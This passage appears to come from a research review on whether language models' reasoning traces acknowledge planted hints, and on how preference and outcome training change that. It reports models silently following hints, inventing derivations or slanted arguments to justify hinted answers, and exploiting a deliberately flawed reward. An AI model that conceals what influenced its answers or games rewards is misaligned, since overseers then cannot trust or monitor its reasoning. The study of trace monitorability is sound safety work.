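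Training on these preferences gave a more consistent result. The method, direct preference optimization (DPO), makes the preferred response in each pair more likely relative to the other. After training, the forbidden information made a larger difference to the model's answers in 7 of 8 comparisons, while the matching difference in acknowledgment grew more slowly or shrank. However, all of these prompts prohibited using the cue. Admitting that a professor's opinion was persuasive breaks no rule, so a reward model may penalise it less.

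Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, found little sign that models' explanations are least reliable about sensitive attributes, as they should be if chat training mainly taught models to hide improper reasons. Like Lewis-Lim and colleagues, they had other models predict a model's answers from its explanation. They counted an explanation as highly misleading if every predictor got the answer wrong. When models estimated people's incomes, changing a person's education made a highly misleading explanation about 1.4 times as likely, and changing the occupation made one about 1.25 times as likely. Changing sex, race or age made almost no difference.

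In one exception, GPT-5.2 let a car continue toward four men instead of swerving into four women, and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, it chose to swerve. But across the moral dilemmas, social attributes such as gender raised the risk of a misleading explanation by only about 10%. Mayne and colleagues conclude that most failures occur because models have difficulty describing the factors that matter most to a task. This makes it less likely that models follow a broad norm of hiding embarrassing influences, although the result concerns explanations in general and planted hints may work differently.

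### OLMo-3 at four stages of training

OLMo-3, an open model whose developers published checkpoints from throughout its training, gives the clearest view of the separate stages. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* compares four checkpoints of the 32-billion-parameter version, taken after pretraining, supervised training on examples, DPO, and a final stage of reinforcement learning. The hint was a wrong answer in a block of metadata placed before the question. Each checkpoint answered the same set of 100 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, 20 times. All four could usually answer these questions correctly without the hint.

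Gemini 3 Flash judged the traces. The study measures concealment as the share of hint-followers whose trace doesn't acknowledge the hint, corrected for answers that would have matched the hint anyway.

| Checkpoint | Follow rate | Concealment | Concealing traces that still name the metadata |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.11 | 0.78 | not reported |
| After supervised training | 0.19 | 0.43 | 0.48 |
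| After DPO | 0.15 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| After reinforcement learning | 0.10 | 0.51 | 0.76 |

Most of the base model's high concealment came from failures to produce a usable trace, so it does little to support the idea that silence comes from pretraining. In a blog post on the same experiment, Dhoot, the study's lead author, reports that about 85% of the concealing traces rambled at length without engaging with the metadata, 9% gave the answer before the reasoning, and 6% contained no reasoning. None of these failures shows a habit of deriving answers while leaving out their source. The paper calls the base model's result weak evidence and bases no claim on it, so the study tests the chat-training part of the explanation much better than the pretraining part.

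After supervised training, the model often worked out the right answer, noticed that the metadata gave a different one, and openly switched to it. After DPO, it more often presented the hinted answer as its own result. Dhoot reports that the model changed a constant, sign or arithmetic step to reach that answer in about 42% of the traces examined, and reinterpreted the question to justify it in 63%, with both occurring in some traces. Claude estimated these proportions, and the researchers checked them against their own reading. A trace with an invented derivation is harder to monitor than one that only omits the hint, because it gives the reader a specific false reason for the answer.

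In the final stage, concealment fell only from 0.57 to 0.51, a change that was not statistically significant. This is consistent with a habit that formed earlier and that outcome rewards don't disturb, but the data are also consistent with a meaningful change. At these follow rates, there were about 300 hint-following responses after DPO and 200 after reinforcement learning. If all of them were independent, the 95% range for the change in concealment would run from a fall of about 15 points to a rise of 3. Repeated answers to the same question tend to be similar, so the true range is probably wider. An early 10-point rise in acknowledgment could fit within it. With only one checkpoint after the final stage, the study also can't show whether acknowledgment rose and then fell during that stage.

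The last column is another reason for caution, because it shows that 76% of the traces judged to conceal the hint after reinforcement learning still named the metadata. Dhoot found that the model often cited the metadata's stated success rate of 73% instead of the planted answer. If any mention of the metadata counted as acknowledgment, the rate would be roughly 78% after supervised training, 75% after DPO and 88% after reinforcement learning, so by that measure the final stage did make the model more open. It is also unclear why the judge failed so many of these traces, since its instructions list references to the metadata as grounds for a yes.

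After DPO, the model followed the hint about as often when it reasoned first as when it had to answer immediately. After reinforcement learning, reasoning first reduced the rate of following the hint, net of chance, from 0.19 to 0.07. Outcome training seems to have made the reasoning more useful for rejecting bad hints without clearly making the model more open about the hints it followed.

The training stages are less distinct than their names suggest. The developers' report, *Olmo 3* (2025), describes a final stage with prompts from both verifiable and non-verifiable domains. A checker can't score responses to the non-verifiable prompts against a known answer, so this stage was not purely outcome-based. The preference data came from Delta Learning, a method that *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes as using a heuristic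 to choose the preferred response. That makes it harder to attribute the rise in concealment to raters who disliked admissions.

The same paper reports a parallel change in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3 model, whose rate of sycophantic agreement more than doubled after DPO and stayed high through reinforcement learning. Training only on pairs chosen by the heuristic raised this rate more than training only on pairs judged by a GPT model. Preference training can therefore change how a model responds to social pressure even if nobody penalizes the alternative. The parallel is loose because agreeing with someone and concealing their influence are different behaviours.

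All the concealment results come from one model family, one kind of simple hint and one main judge. A smaller check on 60 graduate-level science questions gave a similar but noisier pattern. The fall in concealment after supervised training is measured from the unreliable base-model figure, so the rise after DPO is more informative. It shows that preference training can make a model less open, at least in this recipe.

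### The gap between traces and final answers

If models have learned that a proper answer shouldn't mention a hint, they might still mention it in a trace that they treat as working notes. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* searched for words related to the hint in 10,506 cases where twelve open-weight models gave the hinted answer. These words appeared only in the trace in 55.4% of cases, in both the trace and the final answer in 32.4%, and only in the final answer in 0.5%.

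Format could explain much of this gap. In most of the examined cases from the models with the largest gaps, the trace discussed the hint at length and the answer was a single letter. None of GPT-OSS-120B's answers in 819 cases contained a hint-related word, although 93.0% of its traces did. A keyword search is more likely to find a match in a long trace than in a short answer, so some of the gap would exist even without any norm about what belongs in an answer.

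Cases where the model explained its answer are better evidence of a norm. In one, the hint claimed to come from unauthorised access to an answer key, and Step-3.5-Flash attributed its answer to "the given information". In another, DeepSeek-R1 recognised in its trace that high blood sugar supported a different option, but its answer gave a new medical argument for the hinted one. Both models had room to mention the hint but wrote something more respectable. The paper reports these patterns from a reading of just over 60 cases, which were too few and too selectively chosen to show how common the patterns are.

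The type of hint also mattered. Hint-related words appeared in the trace but not in the answer in 38.7% of cases with a professor's opinion, 62.7% with unauthorised access and 72.2% with the model's own supposed earlier answer. We would expect this if citing an expert is acceptable but citing a stolen answer key is not. However, the figures pool models that followed each hint at different rates, and some models left out every kind of hint. OLMo-3.1-32B-Think, for example, left the professor out of its answer in 97.4% of cases. A fairer test would require every model to give a short explanation with its answer, then compare the hints within each model.

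The paper hypothesises that outcome-based training causes the gap between traces and answers. Chat training would explain it at least as well, because it scores how the answer reads. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that OpenAI put no direct optimisation pressure on the models' traces, unlike their answers, and warns developers not to show the traces to users without filtering. GPT-OSS-120B often disclosed hints in its traces but never in its answers. A norm that applied only to answers would predict this, but the model's one-letter answers would produce the same result.

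### How rewards on the answer can reach the trace

A norm that a model learns for its answers may carry over to its reasoning trace. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought*, presented at ICLR 2026, identifies two ways that training a model to produce outputs that look safe to a monitor can make the trace less informative, even though the monitor can't see the trace.

One is generalisation. The same weights produce the trace and the answer, so a model that learns to write acceptable-looking answers may also write acceptable-looking traces. If chat training rewards a confident answer that doesn't mention the professor, the model may learn to leave the professor out of everything it writes, including the trace.

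The other mechanism depends on the model writing its answer after the trace and conditioning on it. A trace that mentions the professor makes the answer more likely to mention the professor too. If the reward penalises such answers, it also penalises the traces that tend to lead to them.

The cases in *Why Models Know But Don't Say* give a rough idea of how large this second effect could be. The answer contained a hint-related word in 3,402 of the 9,222 cases (37%) where the trace did, and in 48 of the 1,284 cases (4%) where the trace didn't. Suppose a grader deducts 0.1 from the reward when the answer mentions the hint. The average deduction is then 0.037 after a trace that mentions the hint and 0.004 after one that doesn't, so R1 − R0 is about −0.033. That is larger in size than the +0.02 in the earlier examples and has the opposite sign. Some of the link between trace and answer comes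 from differences between the twelve models, so the effect within a single model could be smaller.

By the same calculation, if a model's answers never mention hints whatever its trace contains, as with GPT-OSS-120B, a penalty on those answers does not favour one trace over another. The trace is then protected unless the norm generalises to it from the answers. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* introduces a remedy for each problem and reports a better trade-off between monitorability and task performance than regular training.

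A reward that only checks whether the answer is B or C produces neither effect, because it doesn't depend on how the answer looks. The effects matter for the plateau if developers combine answer-checking with rewards for style, helpfulness or safety, or if earlier chat training has already extended the norm to traces. For example, the model's silence about nationality in the loan-approval experiment may have been such a habit.

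### Which habits outcome training amplifies

The explanation also assumes that reinforcement learning mostly selects among things a model already does. Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Echo Chamber* by pretraining small models from scratch, so they knew exactly what the pretraining data contained. The data included solved mathematics problems from three datasets, each with a recognisable format. Two datasets had solutions in code and one had solutions in ordinary language. The researchers then trained the models on grade-school mathematics with a plain outcome reward.

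The models' outputs quickly converged on one format, and the others largely disappeared. A 150-million-parameter model made this switch within its first pass through the training questions, when its accuracy also improved most. Its chance of producing at least one right answer in 64 attempts fell slightly by the end of training, a sign that its solutions had become less varied. A KL penalty ten times as strong preserved some solutions in another format, with similar accuracy.

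Training also refined details within the chosen format. In one dataset, each solution began with a comment that copied out the question. A model pretrained only on that dataset followed its conventions more closely as training continued, even though the reward did not score these comments. A habit of rereading the prompt could become more common in a larger model in the same way.

The same experiments provide the best evidence that the most common habit at the start does not always become dominant. Neither a format's starting share nor its starting accuracy reliably predicted the result. One model initially wrote 62% of its solutions in one code format and 28% in another, but training made the second format dominant. When the researchers doubled the first format's dataset in pretraining, the starting proportions were similar, but the first format became dominant even though it was less accurate.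 In a model with 1 billion parameters, ordinary language became dominant even though it was the rarest format at the start and less accurate than one of the code formats.

These reversals suggest how inherited habits could produce both an early rise and a plateau. Suppose a model writes 30% of its traces in a discursive style and 70% in a terse style, and acknowledges hints in 40% of the discursive traces and 5% of the terse ones. Its overall acknowledgment rate is 15.5%. If the discursive style takes over, the rate rises quickly to 40% and then stops, because no terse traces are left to replace. If the terse style takes over, the rate falls to 5%. Pretraining and chat training would have set the rate for each style, and outcome training would only have changed how often the model used each one. This could also help explain why acknowledgment rose in some training runs and fell slightly in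 others.

Zhao and colleagues didn't test hints, and their models were far smaller than current reasoning models. Training also changed more than the format. Models trained on grade-school problems improved by up to about 10 percentage points on harder competition problems, and some of the corrected errors may reflect better reasoning within a style. Outcome training might similarly change how often a model acknowledges hints within a style, if acknowledging them helped it answer correctly.

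Rewards that directly target a habit of silence can also break it. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) found that supervised training taught models to detect what had influenced their answers but didn't reliably make them state it. Reinforcement learning that rewarded explanations for matching the actual influences did make them state it reliably. The models could recognise an influence before they habitually stated it, so at least some of their silence did not come from an inability to report it.

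## Influences that change the answer without being put into words

A hint can change a model's answer without being mentioned in the trace. If a model can't put some influences into words, its rate of acknowledging hints would level off below 100% even if it disclosed every influence it could. Whether this explains the plateau depends on how hints affect the answer and whether models could report the hints they leave out.

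### Three routes from a hint to an answer

In the chemistry question, the model answers C without the professor's hint and B with it. The table gives three ways the hint could have caused the change.

| Route | What the trace might say | Likely answer with the same trace but no hint |
|---|---|---|
| Direct: the hint acts on the answer and bypasses the trace | "I should compare the possible products. The answer is B." | C |
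| Slanted: the hint changes the reasoning, which then leads to the answer | "The base is bulky, so elimination should win. The answer is B." | B, or at least B more often than before |
| Named: the trace gives the hint as a reason | "The professor probably knows this reaction, so I'll choose B." | B |

Every sentence in the slanted trace could be reasonable. Without the hint, the model might have gone on to check the effect of temperature and found that a low temperature favours substitution, which gives C, but the hint made it stop before that check.

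The direct and slanted cases count the same in the acknowledgment rate because neither trace mentions the professor. A monitor can check the argument in the slanted trace and find the missing step, but the direct trace has nothing to check. Even a trace that names the professor may have had little effect on the answer, because the model could still take the letter B straight from the prompt.

The OLMo-3 traces described in the previous section include likely examples of all three routes. The base model's empty traces suggest the direct route. The supervised model shows the named route when it openly switches to the answer in the metadata. The reworked derivations after preference training resemble the slanted route.

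### Why some hints need written steps

A language model produces each token in one pass through a fixed number of layers. To follow a hint that gives the answer as B, it only has to find that letter in the prompt and make it more likely in the answer. A single pass can do this, so the trace doesn't need to contain anything about the hint.

Suppose instead that the hint gives the answer as the remainder when X + G is divided by 4, with the letters numbered from A = 0. X is 23 and G is 6, so the sum is 29, the remainder is 1 and the hinted option is B. A model that can't do all of this in one pass has to write down an intermediate result, such as 29, for later passes to read. Anyone reading the trace would then see the calculation.

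Emmons and colleagues made this argument in the 2025 paper *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* and tested it on Google's Gemini models. They planted hints to wrong answers in metadata around graduate-level science questions. Simple hints gave the answer's letter, and complex hints gave a rule for computing it. The models followed the simple hints well above the baseline rate and often concealed that they had. They followed the complex hints at close to the baseline rate, and often wrote out the calculation when they did.

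The replication covered eleven models from six families. It measured how often a model followed a hint without disclosing it, minus how often it chose the same option when given no hint. For simple hints, this difference ranged from 0.03 for gpt-oss-120b and Nemotron3-120b to 0.38 for GPT-5.5. For complex hints, it was close to zero in most models and 0.05 for GPT-5.5. The highest value for complex hints was 0.17 for Qwen3.5-122B, which received a different kind of complex hint from the others. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed complex hints fairly often but almost always disclosed doing so.

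Much of the fall came from models following complex hints less often. The results don't show whether the models failed to decode the hints or were less willing to act on them after spelling them out. When models did follow a hint, almost all of them concealed complex hints less often than simple ones, but these rates are uncertain because there were few such cases.

The judge also tested disclosure differently for the two kinds of hint. For a simple hint, it checked whether the trace referred to or relied on the supplied answer, and for a complex hint, whether the trace performed the calculation. A trace could pass the second test by doing the calculation and then justifying B on chemical grounds. This would alert a careful reader, but it is a weaker acknowledgment than giving the hint as the reason for the answer.

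The replication also measured how much each model needed written steps by subtracting its accuracy at decoding a hint immediately from its accuracy with a trace. This varied by model and hint. Most models could solve small logic puzzles immediately, but OLMo-3-32B's accuracy without a trace fell from 0.83 on the easiest puzzles to 0.04 on the hardest. For hints that involved multiplying large numbers, a trace raised GPT-5.5's accuracy by 0.44 to 0.56 but Opus 4.8's by at most 0.12. These hints were easier than they looked because they required only the remainder after dividing by 4, which depends on the last two digits of each number.

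Later models may therefore not need to write out steps to use a hint that requires them today. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic published in July 2026, traces how Claude Opus 4.5 answers (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 without writing anything first. The intermediate values 21 and 42 become prominent at successive layers, followed by the answer, 49.

The need to write out a calculation doesn't fully explain why models disclose complex hints. Models in the replication usually wrote it out even when they could have done it silently. Across all combinations of model and hint type, the rate at which models followed a hint without mentioning it never exceeded 0.30. The paper conjectures that training after pretraining may reinforce this habit. Models may also be more likely to show their working for a puzzle than for a hint that simply gives the answer's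 letter. In either case, if training can strengthen the habit, other training could also weaken it.

### How far answers depend on the trace

Yu and colleagues measured whether outcome-based training makes models use their traces. They called their first measure the causal importance of reasoning (CIR). Suppose that a trace has T tokens. Cut it off after the first k tokens, make the model answer, and let p_k be the probability of the answer it originally gave. With the complete trace, that probability is p_T. Then

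CIR = (1/T) × the sum, for k = 1 to T, of JS(p_k, p_T)

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between two yes-or-no distributions with those probabilities. It is zero when the probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart. If the probability of B is 0.85 at the start of the trace and 0.90 at the end, each term is at most about 0.003, using natural logarithms. If the probability is 0.25 for the first half and 0.90 for the second, CIR is about 0.12.

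The second measure, sufficiency of reasoning (SR), tests whether a reader could get the answer from the trace alone. Yu and colleagues removed the final answer from the trace and gave the rest to another model, GPT-4o-mini, once with the question and once without it:

SR = 1 if the other model gives the same answer both times, and 0 otherwise

SR is a lenient test because a trace can pass it while skipping steps. Neither SR nor CIR measures whether the trace acknowledges what influenced the answer. A slanted but complete argument for B could score well on both, while a trace that names the professor could have a CIR near zero.

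Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B separately on 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of puzzles and other problems with automatic checkers. CIR fell on 19 tasks and SR on 17. On 18 tasks, CIR ended below 0.1. Tasks that scored higher before training tended to score higher afterwards (correlation 0.40 for CIR and 0.62 for SR). In geometry, traces tended to include concrete calculations that led to the answer. In matrix puzzles, accuracy could improve even as the traces shrank to vague plans.

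CIR can be low even when the answer depends on the trace. If the probability of B jumped from 0.25 to 0.90 after the first tenth of the trace, CIR would be only about 0.024, even though those early tokens determined the answer. The rest of the trace might be careful checking that happened to confirm it.

A control experiment makes this less likely to be the main explanation. Yu and colleagues trained other copies of the model to answer immediately, with all other settings the same. On average, the copies trained to reason were 0.053 less accurate than these on tasks where CIR and SR both ended below 0.15, and 0.18 more accurate on the other tasks. In the first group, the model could learn about as much without a trace, so there was little need for its answer to depend on one.

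These tasks contained no planted hints, but a model that can solve a puzzle without using its trace should be able to copy a letter from the prompt even more easily. Yu and colleagues prevented the decline in CIR and SR with worked examples or additional rewards, so the decline is not a fixed limit on these models.

Li and colleagues found a clearer shift toward the direct route in models that score image quality. They gave each model one image with the trace it had written for another, then compared its scores with human ratings of both images. The table shows rank correlations on one test set, before and after training with a reward for accurate scores.

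| Model | Correlation with ratings of the image shown | Correlation with ratings of the image the trace describes |
|---|---|---|
| 7B, before training | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| 7B, after training | 0.81 | 0.36 |
| 32B, before training | −0.04 | 0.58 |
| 32B, after training | 0.39 | 0.67 |

Before training, both models scored the image described in the trace and almost ignored the one they were given. After training, the smaller model relied mainly on the given image, while the larger model used it more than before but still relied more on the trace. Image scoring may favour answering directly from the image, since a model can judge blur or noise without working through written steps.

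Outcome training also changed how strongly the 7B model followed hints in the prompt. Li and colleagues added an unverified preliminary rating of 4.5 or 1.5 to each prompt. When the higher rating accompanied better images in about 90% of training cases, switching from the low rating to the high one raised the trained model's score for the same image by 1.37 points, compared with 0.82 for the untrained model. When the ratings were random during training, the effect was only 0.01. The experiment doesn't separate the direct effect of the rating from its effect through the trace.

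Some models trained on outcomes don't move to the direct route. When the nationality in the prompt changed, the loan-approval model usually still followed its old trace, which gave a slanted description of the applicant's finances.

### Hints that nudge the reasoning

Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) provide the best evidence on slanted traces in *Thought Branches*, where they moved traces written with a hint into prompts without one. They asked DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-14B each general-knowledge question 100 times with a professor's wrong suggestion and 100 times without it. They kept 40 questions on which the hint made the suggested answer at least 10 percentage points more likely. For each, they picked one trace that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the professor.

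They then put the first sentence of the trace after the question, with no hint, and had the model complete the reasoning 100 times. They repeated this with the first two sentences, the first three and so on. The share of completions that gave the hinted answer usually rose gradually as sentences were added, which suggests that many small choices had each moved the reasoning toward that answer. If the hint had acted only on the answer, the copied reasoning should have made little difference. If it had acted through one bad step, the share should have jumped when that step appeared.

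Small nudges can add up to a large effect. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of reaching B, and each of ten choices in its reasoning multiplies the odds of B by 1.2. The odds grow from 0.25 to about 1.55, so the chance of B rises to 61%. A monitor might find nothing wrong with any single choice.

The choice of traces could account for part of the rise. Every selected trace ended at the hinted answer, so its later sentences would probably favour that answer even if the hint had done nothing. The early and middle sentences are therefore more informative than the conclusion. Macar and colleagues also compared their full set of traces with and without hints, and found that the word "Wait" appeared 30% less often in the hinted ones. Models often write "Wait" before they reconsider a step, so the hint may have worked partly by making the model less likely to reconsider, as in the chemistry example.

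The same study found a similar pattern in hiring decisions, where the influence was a candidate's name. Qwen3-8B assessed identical résumés under names that suggested different genders and ethnicities, which models almost never mention in their reasoning traces for such decisions. For example, sentences that called a candidate overqualified tended to lead to rejection. On average, the kinds of sentence in the trace accounted for 77.5% of the difference in decisions between Black women and White men. This figure comes from a regression that was significant for five of the eight résumés, so it is weaker evidence than an experiment that changed the sentences.

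Other hints depend much less on the trace to change the answer. Zaman and Srivastava replaced the whole trace with three dots in cases where small chat models had silently followed a hint. The answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and the highest rate was 60%. In the remaining cases, the hinted prompt was enough to produce the same answer without the reasoning. The original trace may still have contributed, because a model can have two routes to the same answer, and removing the trace blocks only one. A separate mediation analysis found that traces could carry part of a hint's effect without mentioning the hint.

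Both unnamed routes therefore occur, and the share of each probably varies with the model and the hint. The slanted route makes the hint harder to acknowledge in one respect, because no single step contains the decision to follow the professor. The model would have to recognise a bias spread across its reasoning. It could still say that the prompt contained the professor's opinion and that this might have affected its judgment.

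### Cannot say or does not say

A model might omit a hint because it can't identify the hint's influence, or because it has no habit of mentioning it. Researchers can investigate this with a probe, a small predictor trained on a model's internal activations. In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) used probes on three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. They removed traces that explicitly mentioned the hint, then tried to recover the hinted option from the activations at the end of the remaining traces.

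The probes identified the hinted option more than 86% of the time in every setting for Qwen and Gemma, and less often, though well above chance, for Llama. They also worked when the model had rejected the hint, so their success shows only that the model still had the information, not that it affected the answer. Accuracy was high at the start of the trace, near chance in the middle and high again near the end, possibly because the model returns to the hint as it prepares to answer. The drop in the middle doesn't rule out that the hint gradually influenced the reasoning, because the model can favour the content of the hinted option without representing that the hint named it.

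A harder task was to predict whether the model had followed the hint or would have chosen the same option anyway. After the trace was complete, probes did this better than GPT-5-nano reading the trace. Probes that used activations from before the trace began did about as well as GPT-5-nano did with the complete trace. This suggests that whether the hint will change the answer is often settled before the model writes anything. However, the probes may have relied partly on how sure the model was of its own answer, which would help predict the hint's effect without representing its influence.

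*Making LLMs Say What They Think* (2026) uses a linear probe to train models toward traces that match their internal reliance on a hint. To label examples for the probe, it compares the probability of the hinted answer with and without the hint, using a threshold of 0.1. This comparison can reveal an influence even when the most likely answer stays the same. For example, a professor's opinion could raise the probability of B from 60% to 85%.

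A probe can find information that the model cannot report. *Verbalizable Representations* looks for the part of a model's activity that the model can put into words. For each word in the vocabulary, it finds a direction in the activations that, on average over a thousand prompts, makes the model more likely to produce that word, now or later. For a typical concept, these directions held only 6 to 7% of the variation in the activations that represented it. Replacing that part put a different concept among the model's five most likely reports in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when the rest was replaced.

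In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued passages that had a fixed line width. It broke lines at about the right place, but no numbers appeared among its most reportable concepts. When asked for the length of a line, the model represented numbers in reportable form, and in one case it answered 46. Changing the reportable number from the forties to the sixties changed that answer to 65, but did not affect where the model broke lines when it continued the passage.

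A simple hint could work in a similar way. The professor's opinion might shift the answer to B without taking a form the model can report, then take that form when someone asks about the hint. The model would then leave the hint out by default but could mention it if asked. The line-width result also gives a reason to distrust the model's reply, because researchers could change either the number the model reported or the information that controlled its line breaks without changing the other. A model could likewise correctly report that the professor favoured B and be wrong about whether this had decided its answer. This comparison is an inference, since the experiments used line widths and not planted hints.

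OpenAI's follow-up questions have the same problem, because the hint was still in the prompt when the models answered. A fairer test would ask the same question in cases where the hint changed the answer and in cases where the model would have given the hinted answer anyway. If models answered yes equally often in both, they would be guessing from the prompt. Mirtaheri and Belkin's data already divide cases this way, although their experiments use probes rather than the models' own reports.

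The self-explanation experiments in the previous section give stronger evidence that some silence is a matter of habit, since training made models state influences they could already detect. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) tests influences that are already in words. It inserts a fragment into the model's own reasoning, such as an instruction to leave Einstein out of an answer because pseudo-scientific groups have misused his name. The inserted reasoning changes the models' answers, but the models don't disclose its influence. A lack of words for the reason can't explain this silence, because the reason is written in the model's own trace.

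### How much of the plateau this could explain

Let u be the share of answer-changing cases in which the model can't name the influence, and s the share of the others in which it does. The acknowledgment rate is then

acknowledgment rate = (1 − u) × s

The silent cases in *Why Models Know But Don't Say* suggest a rough upper limit of 12% for u. If u is 12%, a plateau at 50% would require s to be about 57%. Of the 50 percentage points missing from full acknowledgment, at most 12 would then come from inability and at least 38 from influences the model could name but didn't.

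The acknowledgment rates Young reports vary widely, even between models of the same size, which also suggests that inability explains only part of the gap. The models may differ in what they can report, but that seems unlikely to account for the whole range. The renewed rise in Xiong and colleagues' two-stage runs is also evidence against a fixed limit.

Inability to report an influence may matter more for hints that don't resemble reasons, such as the metadata and black squares that Zaman and Srivastava's models rarely mentioned even over many samples. But DeepSeek-R1 sometimes described the influence of a black square, so at least one model can report this kind of influence.

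The direct route can contribute to the plateau even if the model can name every hint. When a hint works without written steps, neither the task nor an outcome reward requires the model to mention it. Whether it does depends on its habits, so the rate of acknowledgment can level off at different values. When a hint needs written steps, working through them puts part of its influence in the trace. This helps explain why acknowledgment differs between types of hint, but it doesn't predict where acknowledgment will plateau for simple hints.

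This account also doesn't predict an early rise in acknowledgment. Acknowledgment would rise if training moved influences from the unnamed routes into words, but naming a professor doesn't help a model copy the letter B. As models learn to do more in a single pass, they should need written steps less often, which would push acknowledgment down. On eight of Yu and colleagues' tasks, plain outcome training quickly cut CIR from about 0.1 to 0.05, and it stayed low. They chose those tasks for their poor final scores, so the drop is not typical, but it shows that the trace can lose importance early in training.

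Testing simple and complex hints at every checkpoint would help measure how much disclosure depends on the model needing to write a hint out to use it. If a model has to write out a complex hint to follow it, the trace should reveal that hint from the start of training, so disclosure would have little room to rise. Disclosure of simple hints could still rise as the model's other habits changed. An equal rise for both kinds would suggest a general change in how the model writes its traces.

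## Training changes that test the explanations

Several explanations can fit the same acknowledgment curve, so ordinary training runs rarely separate them. Changing one part of the training while keeping the rest is more informative. Researchers have changed the habits a model starts with, added rewards that depend on the trace, and altered the update while leaving the reward alone. The explanations predict different results:

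| Explanation | Teach acknowledgment before outcome training | Reward the trace as well as the answer | Limit what the answer learns directly from the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reward is indifferent | Outcome training doesn't push the rate back to its old level | The rewarded property improves | No prediction, because the reward is the same |
| Brevity | The new acknowledgments wear away if words cost reward | The property improves if the payment exceeds the cost of the words | Little change |
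| Inherited habits | Different starting rates lead to different final rates | The property improves, slowly if it was rare | Little change |
| Some influences never reach words | Every starting point meets the same ceiling | Payment has no effect above the ceiling | Acknowledgment rises if the hint now has to pass through the trace |

### Teaching acknowledgment first

Turpin, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, changed the starting behavior of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a chat model that almost never acknowledged hints. They looked for questions where a hint had changed the model's answer but the model hadn't acknowledged it. They then had Claude Sonnet 4 edit the reasoning the model had written without the hint, changing as little as possible, so that it gave the hint as the reason for switching answers. On one legal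 question, the model's original reasoning rejected option B and chose C. Claude added that an earlier response pointed to B and that this was affecting the analysis, and changed the final answer to B.

Turpin and colleagues then trained the model on these edited traces and on ordinary reasoning for questions where the hint had made no difference. They used only two kinds of hint in training, a black square beside an option and an answer the model had supposedly given earlier. They kept five other kinds for testing, including the professor's opinion.

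The model then underwent outcome-based reinforcement learning with a deliberately flawed reward. On 90% of the questions, a hint pointed to a wrong answer, and the model earned reward for giving that answer. The other 10% had no hint and rewarded the right answer. The reward did not depend on the trace, and the KL penalty was weak (weight 0.001). For comparison, the original model and a copy that had learned to ignore hints underwent the same training.

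The table gives results for the five hints missing from the supervised examples. The last two columns are approximate counts per 1,000 hinted responses, calculated from the average rates.

| Preparation | Acknowledgment rate before | Acknowledgment rate after | Open and silent following before | Open and silent following after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 11% | 8 and 92 | 110 and 880 |
| Learned to ignore hints | 4% | 1% | 1 and 24 | 10 and 990 |
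| Learned to acknowledge hints | 43% | 94% | 45 and 60 | 940 and 60 |

All three models ended up following the hints at least 99% of the time. They had the same reward and training questions, so differences in their preparation must explain why their acknowledgment rates ranged from 1% to 94%. This strongly supports the idea that earlier habits determine how often a model acknowledges hints by the end of training. It also counts against a fixed limit on what the model can put into words, at least for these hints, because an 8-billion-parameter model went from acknowledging them 8% of the time to 94%.

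The model that had not first learned to acknowledge hints behaved much as expected if reward does not depend on disclosure. Following hints openly and following them silently both earned reward, both became at least nine times as common, and the acknowledgment rate hardly changed. In the model that had learned to acknowledge hints, open following grew about twentyfold while silent following did not grow. Its acknowledgment rate therefore rose, whereas it would have stayed near 43% if the earlier habit had merely persisted.

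Turpin and colleagues had predicted that such a model would find it easier to exploit the reward by reasoning openly about the hint. The formula for the push on acknowledgment gives one reason. A trace that mentions the hint almost always ends at the rewarded answer, while a trace that starts with the subject matter usually ends at another answer and gets no reward. This difference in reward is large for both models, but only the prepared model acknowledges hints often enough to benefit. At the start of training, about 31% of its groups of eight samples would contain an open follower, compared with 6% for the unprepared model.

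That doesn't fully explain the result, because silent following was slightly more common than open following even in the prepared model. The outcome training also included the two hints from the supervised examples, which the model already acknowledged 54% of the time, and this may have helped reinforce open following. But Turpin and colleagues report that including them improved the results only slightly. Perhaps a single stock sentence that names the hinted option is easier to reinforce than a new argument for a wrong answer on each question.

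Another run left three hints out of both training stages. The prepared model still learned to follow these hints in 72% of cases and acknowledged them 74% of the time. It followed them silently in 15% of its responses, compared with 63% for the unprepared model. The habit of acknowledging hints therefore extended to untrained ones, although all seven hints were fairly similar.

These results come from one chat model and a reward that made hints worth following on nearly every question. They show that outcome training can amplify a habit of disclosure, but not how the habit would change if hints were rare or usually misleading.

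### A few worked examples

Yu and colleagues changed the model's starting point in a different way, by showing it how to write out useful steps before outcome training. They chose eight puzzle tasks on which outcome training had left causal importance (how much the answer depends on the trace) and sufficiency (whether a reader can get the answer from the trace alone) close to zero. They had OpenAI's o3-mini write solutions as if teaching a student, then trained Qwen2.5-3B on 2, 8, 64 or 512 of these traces, without their final answers, before applying outcome training.

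| Worked examples | Causal importance after outcome training | Sufficiency after outcome training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 0.05 | below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18 to 0.28 | 0.45 to 0.5 |
| 64 | about 0.4 | about 0.65 |
| 512 | about 0.4 | about 0.75 |

Two to eight examples can't have given the model much new knowledge, so their effect suggests that it could already write useful traces but seldom did. Both measures kept rising during the outcome training that followed, which suggests that this training doesn't always weaken the link between trace and answer.

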